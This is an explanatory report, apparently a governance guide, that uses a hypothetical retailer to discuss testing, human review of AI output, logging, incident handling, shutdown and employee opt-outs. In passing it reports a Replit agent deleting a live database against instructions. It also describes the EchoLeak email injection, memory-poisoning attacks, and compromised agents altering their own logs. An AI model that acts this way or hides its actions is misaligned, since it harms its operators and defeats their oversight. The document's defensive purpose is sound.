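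But the Microsoft team's experience also supports testing the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the surrounding databases and filters will probably miss important weaknesses. They also found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematical ones that require access to the model's inner workings. This makes useful testing easier for small teams, though small-time fraudsters can use the same simple attacks.

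How Brennick should split testing with its supplier depends on the harm. It can mostly trust the supplier on weapons and hate speech, with a small sample of prompts to check that its own instructions haven't weakened the model's refusals. Brennick has to test for itself whether the chatbot gets the returns policy right, keeps customers' orders apart and stays within the refund limits. The staff assistant needs the least work, but someone should still check that a sales rep can't use it to pull up salary files, because the supplier doesn't know which employees may see which files.

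Based on the hours from the Singapore pilot, a first round of testing for the chatbot might take one person two or three weeks. That is a reasonable amount of time for a system that serves 20,000 customers a month. If Brennick can't spare the time, it should limit the chatbot to finding the right page of the website and linking to it. The chatbot could still pick the wrong page, but it couldn't give customers a made-up returns policy.

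## Who checks what the model produces?

Testing before launch can't find every fault, so some wrong answers and mistaken actions appear only once a system is in use. Firms mostly rely on people to catch them. The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027, and suppliers' terms already require human review for some high-stakes uses. Neither covers most of what a company like Brennick does with AI, so Brennick has to decide who checks what, and when.

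### Before, afterwards or only on an alarm

A person can approve each output before it takes effect, check a sample afterwards, or step in only when an alarm goes off.

A reviewer who must approve every output has a chance to stop each error. If a draft reply gives a customer 60 days to return a lamp instead of 30, a Brennick employee can correct it before sending. But she can catch only the errors she has the time and information to notice. A draft that quotes the right policy but describes another customer's order looks fine unless she opens the order.

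Sampling takes much less time and is good for finding patterns. If somebody reads 50 of yesterday's chatbot conversations and four of them quote an old returns policy, Brennick knows its lookup is broken. But by then customers have already received the wrong answer, and a rare mistake may not turn up in the sample for weeks. Sampling works best for errors that are frequent and easy to correct.

An alarm alerts a person when a measure passes a set limit, for example when the order agent pays out more than €500 in refunds in a day. It takes almost no staff time when it doesn't go off, but it catches only the problems its designers thought of. The refund alarm would not go off if the agent started sending lamps to customers' old addresses. Complaints also work as an alarm, but a customer who is wrongly told that she can't return a lamp may believe it and not complain.

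### Three figures for human checking

Surveys and company disclosures give very different impressions of how common human checking is. The figures below come from DSIT's survey of AI adoption, ISACA's poll of IT professionals (2026), and the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO dataset of disclosures.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | British businesses using AI | At least some human input or checking | 84% |
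| DSIT | British businesses using AI | Significant human input or checking | 67% |
| ISACA | IT professionals worldwide | People approve most AI-generated actions before execution | 36% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 companies | A publicly reported policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |

DSIT's question was the easiest to answer yes to, because it covered "input" as well as checking and respondents decided for themselves what "significant" meant. A firm whose staff wrote careful prompts but barely read the results could arguably count. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said they always reviewed outputs. But the person who had used the tool usually checked its output themselves, and only a few firms had a set procedure, such as a checklist. One large company used ChatGPT mainly for time-saving tasks and saw no need for oversight.

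Medium-sized firms reported less checking than others: 77% did at least some, compared with 87% of both large and micro businesses. The 77% is probably based on about 140 firms, which gives it a margin of error of around seven points. Large firms were more likely than medium-sized ones to use AI for automation or plan to, so greater use of automation doesn't explain the gap.

ISACA asked whether people approved AI actions, which is a stricter test than whether they reviewed outputs, because a review can happen after an output has taken effect. In its survey, 26% of respondents said people reviewed selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people intervened only when alerted, and 20% didn't know. Respondents could apparently choose only one answer, although a company could use all three methods for different systems.

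The 12.4% covers only what companies publish. Brennick could fall within DSIT's 84% because its staff read the assistant's drafts, but outside ISACA's 36% because its agent pays small refunds without approval. It could also fall outside the 12.4% because its website doesn't mention either practice. None of these figures measures how many errors the checkers catch.

### What it costs to read every draft

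Suppose Brennick has a model draft replies to customers' emails and a person approves each one. At 600 drafts a day and two minutes each, review takes 20 hours a day, or the work of 2.5 full-time employees. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, reviewers see 12 wrong drafts a day. If they catch 70% of those, an average of 3.6 a day reach customers.

Reviewing drafts could still be worthwhile. If staff used to spend six minutes writing each reply, the same emails took 60 hours. But the saving depends on each review taking only two minutes. If checking a draft properly means opening the customer's order and takes four minutes, Brennick needs five people.

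Hospitals have tried a similar arrangement for answering patients' messages, with mixed results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to drafts from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, spent more time reading and saved no time replying. In live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and didn't consistently save time, though many felt less burdened. Brennick would probably do better, because GPT-4 is now an old model and medical advice needs more care than a reply about a lamp.

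Sampling would cost much less, since checking one draft in ten takes two hours a day. At the same catch rate, the reviewer would find about four errors in a five-day week, after the customers had received them. If a change to the system prompt doubled the error rate, she would find about eight. But even at the original error rate, she would find eight or more in about 6% of weeks, so she might need another week or two to be sure that something had changed. An error that affects one draft in 1,000 would appear in her sample only once every 17 days on average.

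### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and recent experiments suggest it may be too high. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they did it at least some of the time. The survey relied on self-reports, whereas in an experiment the researchers know which answers are wrong and can count how many people accept them.

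Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either correct or faulty answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The gap between those two conditions was large by the usual standard (a Cohen's h of 0.81, against a threshold of 0.8). Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

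The third experiment tested a remedy by paying half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and telling them immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. These participants got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. If Brennick's reviewers caught errors at those rates, between seven and ten of the 12 bad drafts would get through each day.

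Feedback had a clearer effect in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, and could then change their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, consistently accurate models persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, the wrong models persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate models were no more persuasive.

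Deferring to the model was sometimes reasonable in these studies. In an earlier trial, students choosing between two options got only 47% of Jones and colleagues' questions right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. A Brennick employee who has handled returns for ten years is better able to check the model's advice.

Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. This bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work, and stronger among online workers with no stake in the outcome. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*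 found no detectable difference between notes by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have caught.

But expertise only partly protects reviewers from a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and they were wrong far more often than Brennick's drafts would be.

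Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. A Brennick reviewer who rewrites every correct draft adds cost and may introduce errors.

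Reviewers also need enough time to look things up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how well one model reviewed another model's drafts about company accounts. The reviewing model caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. When told that only 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. These results are not direct evidence about human reviewers, but they matter to firms that plan to use a second model as the reviewer.

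Brennick could measure its own catch rate by planting a few drafts with known errors each day and blocking them from being sent. Telling reviewers straight away which ones they missed would give them the feedback that helped in both sets of experiments. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer otherwise reads an average of 49 good drafts for every bad one, and may never hear about the bad ones she approved.

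### Why people stop reading an agent's requests

Agents make approval harder because they act quickly and in long sequences. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that an approver has to follow the agent's plan, its tools and its earlier actions while also doing her own work. Suppose Brennick's agent reads an email, finds an order, checks the returns policy and asks to refund €60. The refund may look reasonable on its own. If the agent picked the wrong order, the approver will notice only if the request shows her the email and the order side by side.

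Approval requests often don't make clear what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the consequences clear, with some cases involving both. A request to run a program called "setup" looks routine, for example, but the user can't tell from its name what the program will do.

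Checking gets worse with repetition. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered questions about handling requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained about having to click something every ten seconds. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of care is probably lower.

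Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

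Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 dangerous commands that people had approved, while people caught only six that it missed, so human review added almost nothing. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own at risk and might have been more careful with their employer's systems. Even so, they would have had to catch several times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode.

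Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who supervise automation for long periods also lose the skills they need to supervise it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them ways to keep up their expertise. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test these measures. At Brennick, the recommendations could mean limiting review shifts to an hour or two and having reviewers write some replies from scratch.

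### Saving approval for risky actions

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks certain actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Under such a system, Brennick's agent might be free to move delivery dates, barred from deleting order records, and required to ask before cancelling an order worth more than €1,000.

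Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to requests that seem important. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete things or to gain extra privileges. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. That comparison is suggestive at best, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most individual requests are harmless.

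Yan (2026) tested this directly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with less encouraging results. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far.

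| | Asked about all 18 actions | Asked about 10 actions chosen by a model | Set their own rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Cutting the number of approval requests almost in half did not make people more careful. The third group did worst, even though its members could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which carries little risk. But 35% to 74% of the people asked, depending on the group, also let it read private messages.

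Yan's test may understate the benefit of asking less often, because 18 requests are too few to wear anyone out. In Anthropic's study, the worst results came after 50 requests. Cutting an employee's requests from 300 a day to 30 could make a real difference, but nobody seems to have tested this on ordinary office work.

Sorting by risk also fails when the risk is misjudged. In a separate test, Yan found that software for sorting an agent's tools let through 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped. Brennick can avoid some of these mistakes by setting fixed limits in its own code, which can reliably check whether an order is worth more than €1,000. But the amount doesn't show whether the agent has picked the wrong customer.

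Firms that buy an agent have less choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial products often offer either a stream of permission requests or an automated reviewer that users can barely control. The supplier may also change the default. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new coding sessions on its Team plan in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. A firm that had never chosen a setting could therefore have moved from human to automated approval without discussing it. Administrators can set a different default. According to Anthropic, Garner Health chose auto mode for all 550 of its employees.

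Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual review for work that affects other teams. Brennick could similarly approve its agent's changes automatically when staff can reverse them, and require a person to approve large cancellations.

The same approach could work for the 600 email drafts. Suppose 120 of them concern electrical safety, refunds or complaints, and these contain nine of the day's 12 errors. Reading only those drafts, for four minutes each, takes eight hours instead of 20. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 90%, about one of the nine errors gets through, compared with nearly three when reviewers rush through all 600 drafts. The three errors in the unread drafts also go out, so the total number of missed errors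 is roughly the same as before, but fewer are serious.

This depends on sorting the right drafts into the pile that gets read. An email with the subject "Return" might mention only in its last line that the lamp gave the customer a shock. Brennick could use two of the 12 hours it saves to check a sample of the unread drafts and see how often the sorting misses such a case.

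## What do firms log, and can they stop a failing system?

When a reviewer or customer finds a mistake, the firm has to work out what the system did, whom else it affected and whether to switch it off. To do this, the firm needs records from before the mistake and a tested shutdown plan. Surveys suggest that most companies lack one or both.

Discussions of AI incidents often mix up three kinds of record. A technical log is a file in which software records each prompt, reply and action. An incident register is a list, kept by people, of what went wrong and what they did about it. An incident report goes outside the firm, for example to the model supplier, a regulator or a public database. A firm can have any of these without the others. Brennick's application might store every chatbot conversation while nobody writes down that eleven customers got the wrong returns deadline.

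### One wrong cancellation

Suppose an electrician with two open orders emails Brennick on 10 November to cancel the smaller one, number 48231. The order agent instead cancels number 48213, an order for sixteen wall lights. A good log of those few seconds would look like this.

| Time | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Application | Receives email 77120 from customer 3391; sends it to the model with system prompt version 14; stores the full request and the model version |
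| 09:14:05 | Model | Calls the order lookup for customer 3391 |
| 09:14:05 | Order database | Returns orders 48213 (€640, packed) and 48231 (€85, not packed) |
| 09:14:08 | Model | Calls the cancellation tool for order 48213 |
| 09:14:08 | Permission check | Allows the call without approval because the order is under €1,000; account used: order-agent |
| 09:14:09 | Order database | Changes order 48213 from "packed" to "cancelled" |

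The lookup returned both orders correctly and the permission check worked, but the model swapped two digits in its call to the cancellation tool. With only the last line of the log, Brennick would know that its agent had cancelled an order, but not whether the customer had mistyped the number, the lookup had failed or the model had made the mistake.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a firm should record when someone attacks an agent. Much of the list also suits ordinary faults. It distinguishes between a broken tool, the wrong choice of tool, the wrong details passed to a tool and tools used in the wrong order, because each needs a different repair. In this case, Brennick's code could refuse any cancellation whose order number isn't in the customer's email.

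Two days later the electrician phones to ask where his lights are, and an employee opens an entry in the incident register. The entry's fields mostly follow a template that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) provides for reports to an outside body.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and stage | 2026-014, initial entry |
| Started | 10 November, 09:14 (estimated; there may be earlier cases) |
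| Detected | 12 November, 11:40 (known), through a customer's phone call |
| Contained | 12 November, 12:05 (known), when IT disabled the cancellation tool |
| What the system did | Cancelled order 48213; the email asked for 48231 |
| System | Order agent, system prompt version 14, in use since 3 November |
| Autonomy | May cancel orders under €1,000 alone; nobody approved this one |
| People affected | One customer (known); others since 3 November (unknown) |
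| Harm | Customer's job delayed; about €45 for express delivery (estimated) |
| Suspected cause | Model put the wrong order number in its call |
| Next step and owner | Customer service manager checks every cancellation since 3 November |

People filling in the template mark dates and amounts as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did separately from why. An employee can therefore open an entry in five minutes without guessing at the cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template includes an end date but doesn't define it. Here, the end date could be Thursday, when Brennick disabled the tool; Friday, when the electrician may get his lights; or the day the agent is fully back in service, which may be another week away.

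### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace accidents. It recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about tools.

Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code around the model. System documentation includes the exact model version, its settings and a log of changes. If version 14 of Brennick's system prompt dropped an instruction to repeat the order number before cancelling, the change log would show it.

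Information about tools covers what each tool can do, what state it was in before and after the agent used it, and any errors. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a person's order history but gives generic advice when it reaches a limit on the number of lookups. Somebody reading the conversation would see only a vague answer, but could find the reason in the tool's error log.

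Some models also produce a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through a task before acting. A trace might contain the false assumption that led to a mistake. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so Brennick shouldn't close a case based on the trace alone.

The framework is a proposal, and its case study shows how hard it is to apply from outside the firm. The case study covers EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. There was too little public information to establish why Copilot had followed the email's instructions. It is unclear how often fuller logs would settle such questions.

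Pustozerova and colleagues add that a firm should record which tools the agent could have used, as well as those it did use, and whose permissions it acted under. The firm should also keep the version number of each document the agent read, or a copy if there is no version number. Otherwise, Brennick may know that its chatbot quoted the returns policy without knowing what the policy said that day. They also warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did, so the agent's account should not be able to edit or delete them.

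### What the supplier holds

Brennick logs what it sends to the model and what comes back. The supplier may keep its own record of the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to its *Your data*. These may include prompts, replies and the results of classifiers, which are programs that label text, for example as harmful or harmless. If a chat appears to break Anthropic's usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

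Suppliers keep these records to enforce their own rules, and customers may not get to see them. Suppliers also know what data they trained the model on and what changed between versions, and they may have reasoning traces that customers never receive. If Brennick's agent began swapping digits after a model update, Brennick could show that the errors started that day, but only the supplier could look for the cause inside the model.

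The supplier's copy is also a poor backup. If a customer complains six weeks after a conversation, OpenAI will normally have deleted its log of it. Some firms have a zero data retention agreement, under which the supplier generally doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them. The firm's own log may then be the only full copy of the text, though Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results under such agreements.

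Retention terms can also depend on the model. Anthropic requires customers without data retention to turn it on to use certain designated models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previews safeguards that are meant to work across several interactions while keeping zero retention. A firm that switches models should therefore check what data the supplier will keep.

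### How many firms are prepared

In the IANS survey of 113 security chiefs, 31% of companies logged and monitored prompts. Some of the others may log prompts without monitoring them. But prompt logs don't necessarily include an agent's actions, so a company that monitors prompts could still have no record of, for example, which orders its agent cancelled.

Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of organisations had incident response procedures specifically for AI. The survey covers American companies with at least 500 staff, so smaller firms probably do worse. Since 57% had a formal AI governance policy, at least 13% had a policy but no AI-specific incident response procedure. This gap is more pressing because 46% already had agents in production.

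A company without AI-specific procedures may still have general ones. DSIT's breaches survey found that 57% of medium-sized British businesses and 76% of large ones had a formal plan for cyber incidents. Such a plan would help Brennick if someone stole the agent's password, but it probably wouldn't cover the electrician's lights, because nobody attacked anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents and similar systems, and 92 of them were safety failures with no attacker.

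Only a minority of the organisations in DSIT's follow-up interviews had tested their plans thoroughly. An interviewee at a large manufacturer said of its untested plan, "This keeps me awake at night."

The figures on shutdown are worse. ISACA (2026) asked IT professionals how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in response to a security incident. 56% didn't know, 32% thought it would take an hour at most, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and another 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process.

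The 56% partly reflects who answered. A privacy officer may not know how to stop a system that a colleague in IT could disable in a minute. The 32% who believed they could stop a system within an hour may be too optimistic. Even if that group included everyone with a regularly tested process, at least 20% of all respondents held this belief without having such a process.

### How to stop an agent

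Someone reachable has to have the authority to stop the agent. If the electrician phones at 11:40 and the only person allowed to switch it off is on a plane, the agent will keep cancelling orders. Brennick could let any customer service team leader pause the agent but require the IT manager's approval to restart it. A mistaken pause creates a few hours of extra work, which is usually less harmful than leaving a faulty agent running.

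A system prompt instruction is no more reliable for stopping the agent than for limiting its refunds. Brennick has several better ways to stop it, but each leaves something running.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the cancellation tool in Brennick's code | Cancellations | Refunds and changes to delivery dates |
| Suspend the agent's account in the order database | All its actions on orders | Reading emails and writing replies |
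| Revoke the key to the supplier's API | New requests to the model | Actions already waiting in Brennick's own software |
| Hold incoming emails | New tasks | Tasks already under way |

Disabling the cancellation tool would be enough in the electrician's case. If a thief had copied the agent's database password, Brennick would also have to revoke the password, because the thief could use it without the agent. Revoking the API key might also shut down the website chatbot if a developer had given both systems the same key. Few companies keep an inventory of such machine accounts, so many would have to work out which systems use which credentials during the emergency.

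*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends a runbook, a written procedure for emergencies. The runbook should cover revoking passwords, isolating documents that contain malicious instructions, returning to an earlier model version and deleting unsafe memories (notes that an agent saves for later tasks). Brennick should copy the logs and memories before deleting anything, or the repair may destroy the evidence.

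People then have to take over the work. If the agent handles 200 emails a day and a person needs four minutes per email, Brennick must find about 13 hours of staff time a day. That may be impossible if the firm moved most of the order team to other jobs after launching the agent. A manager who has nobody to take over the work will be tempted to leave a faulty system on, so the fallback has to be ready before anyone needs the switch.

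Next, Brennick has to correct the mistakes. It can use the log to find every cancellation since version 14 of the prompt went live. Suppose there are 61, and staff compare each with the original email and find four more mistakes. Reinstating an order is easy if the lamps are still in stock. Refunds are harder to reverse, because Brennick may have to ask customers to send the money back.

Some actions can't be undone without a separate backup, even if they are logged. Kumar and colleagues describe a coding agent on the software development platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

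Brennick also has to tell the five customers, preferably before they complain. If the agent had sent one customer's address to another, EU data protection law could require Brennick to notify the Irish regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

For a slow fault like this one, noticing the problem early matters more than shutting the tool down quickly. Five wrong cancellations in about eight working days is roughly one every 13 working hours. At that rate, taking an hour instead of a minute to disable the tool would cause less than a tenth of an extra error on average, while noticing a week earlier would have prevented about three. A quick shutdown matters more when an attack makes the agent pay out refunds, because that could do a lot of damage within minutes.

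Automatic alarms won't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Brennick will probably rely on people's reports even more, so whoever answers the phone needs to know how a caller might describe a fault in the agent.

A rehearsal can be simple. One large entertainment company told DSIT's researchers that it had practised for a ransomware attack in the style of Dungeons & Dragons. Brennick could run a test copy of the agent, phone a team leader without warning and time how long it takes to stop the copy.

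### Why small failures go unrecorded

Suppose a warehouse worker had questioned the cancellation and sent out the wall lights anyway. Whether this counts as an AI incident depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, requires actual harm to people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. Under that definition, even the delay that actually happened to the electrician's job might not count. The AI Act defines "serious incident" even more narrowly.

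Sidhu and colleagues also say it is unresolved whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. This matters for comparing companies, but Brennick can settle it internally by keeping one entry for the fault and listing the five orders under it. It should record near misses the same way. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

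Many failures seem too small to write down. In DSIT's survey, 72% of businesses that hadn't reported their most disruptive cyber breach outside the company said it wasn't significant enough, and 10% said they didn't know whom to tell. Those answers concern external reports of security breaches, but an employee who corrects a wrong date in a chatbot's answer may reason the same way. If thirty colleagues each correct the same date without recording it, nobody learns that the chatbot is using an old policy.

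Staff may not know who should receive a report, either. ISACA found that 20% of respondents didn't know who in their organisation was ultimately responsible for AI, while the rest named the board, the head of technology, the head of security or someone else. In DSIT's survey, only 34% of British businesses had written guidance on whom to notify about a cyber incident. At Brennick, the electrician's call might reach the complaints team, which would record a late delivery, leaving the company no way to connect the complaint to the agent.

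Breaches of staff rules can also go unrecorded. Schellman found that 28% of organisations with a formal acceptable-use policy dealt with violations informally, case by case. An informal conversation may be the right response to a careless prompt, but it leaves no record for the next manager.

Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can also discourage firms from documenting and sharing incidents. A customer's lawyer could use an entry showing that Brennick knew about the wrong cancellations on 4 November and left the agent running until the 12th. But the technical log and the customer's emails may show much the same thing, and Brennick is less likely to fix the fault without the entry. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with protection for the person reporting and the removal of identifying details.

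Few log entries have to be reported outside the firm. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, with deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most others. The duty applies only when there is harm, as Pustozerova and colleagues stress, so a break-in that causes none of the listed harms does not have to be reported under the article. Brennick's agent is not high-risk, and five muddled lamp orders would not count as a serious incident even if it were.

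Voluntary reports can still be useful. If the model repeatedly ignores a clear instruction, Brennick can send its supplier the time, the model version and the request ID, without attaching the customer's email. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from anyone. Other firms could learn from the case, but Brennick would be publicising its own mistake for little in return, so most companies in its position will probably stay silent.

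### How much to keep

More detailed logs make faults easier to trace, but they also record whatever people type. A customer explaining a late return may mention an illness. An employee may ask the company's AI assistant to help word a complaint about her manager, and anyone in IT with access to the log could read it. If staff expect that, some will switch to their own phones, and the company will have no log of what they type there.

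Ezell and colleagues mention storage costs as one reason for deleting logs early, but for a firm of Brennick's size that is a weak reason to keep less, and privacy is a much better one. If each of the chatbot's 20,000 monthly conversations involves five requests of 2,500 words, the full text takes up less than two gigabytes a month.

Replacing names with codes helps only a little. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data, and at Brennick an order number can be traced to a customer. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only what an investigation would need, limiting who can open the logs and recording each time someone does, though they acknowledge that collecting less can make an incident harder to reconstruct.

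Brennick could reduce the conflict by keeping records of actions longer than conversations. The agent's tool calls, permissions and version numbers contain little personal information beyond an order number, so keeping them for a year seems reasonable. The log can refer to a customer's email by number instead of copying it, provided the original stays available for as long as it is needed to interpret the log. Brennick might keep chatbot conversations for 90 days, or longer if someone opens an incident. It could keep the staff assistant's prompts for a shorter time and open them only to investigate a specific incident, with a second person's approval.

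Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six months of logs that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems may be too short to detect an attack that builds up gradually, for example through false notes planted in an agent's memory. That is a good reason to keep records of the agent's actions and memory changes for longer, but a weak reason to keep every customer's conversation. If a firm deletes conversations sooner, though, and a customer complains in month five that the chatbot promised her a refund, her screenshot may be the only record of that promise.

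## Can employees opt out?

An employee who objects to AI at work may want to avoid using it, avoid being monitored or judged by it, or keep her own work out of the data that trains it. At Brennick, a customer service employee who would rather write her own replies has almost no legal right to refuse. A warehouse worker who doesn't want software to set his shifts has some protection against decisions that no person really makes. A sales rep who doesn't want the company to train a sales assistant on ten years of his emails has to rely on general data protection law.

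### Declining to use AI

Employers can generally tell staff which tools to use, and neither the AI Act nor California's new rules on automated decisions gives employees a right to refuse an AI tool. If Brennick told its customer service team to start every reply from a model's draft, it could discipline an employee who refused, much as it could for refusing to use the order system. Employees might have other legal grounds to refuse. For example, an employer may have to make an exception for a blind employee whose screen reader doesn't work with the tool.

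A union contract can give workers a real opt-out. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement barred Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT, and let writers use it if the studio agreed. The union won these terms after a strike of almost five months, and few mid-sized firms face a union that strong.

Some employers have made AI use compulsory. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce software company Shopify, told staff that he expected all of them to use AI well and that performance reviews would include questions about it. He said he didn't think it was feasible to opt out of learning the skill. Later that year Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, missed a deadline to start using AI coding tools. Both companies employ thousands of people and make software, so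 they are a poor guide to what a mid-sized retailer would do.

Strict requirements to use AI seem to be rare. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026) covers 918 American workers recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Only 4% said they had to use AI. Another 26% said their leadership strongly encouraged it, and 56% said their employer allowed it but nobody pushed it. But in response to a separate question about tools, 22% said they had official ones they were "expected to use", which can feel much like a requirement when the expectation comes from whoever decides their pay rise.

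### Declining to be monitored or judged

The AI Act treats some employment software as high-risk, including systems that evaluate workers' performance or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. *Article 26* of the Act requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system on them, but it does not give workers a right to opt out. If Brennick bought software that scored warehouse workers on their performance, it would have to tell them, but it could still score a worker who objected.

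Like the rest of Article 26, the notice duty starts on 2 December 2027 and generally doesn't apply to systems already in use by then. A scoring tool that Brennick installs in early 2027 could therefore run for years without this notice. Brennick still couldn't keep the tool secret, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires employers to tell staff what personal data they collect and why.

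Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to a right to refuse. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This would cover a dismissal but not the choice of a loading bay. An employer can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the worker, the law authorises it, or the worker explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee may be afraid to refuse. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can still contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

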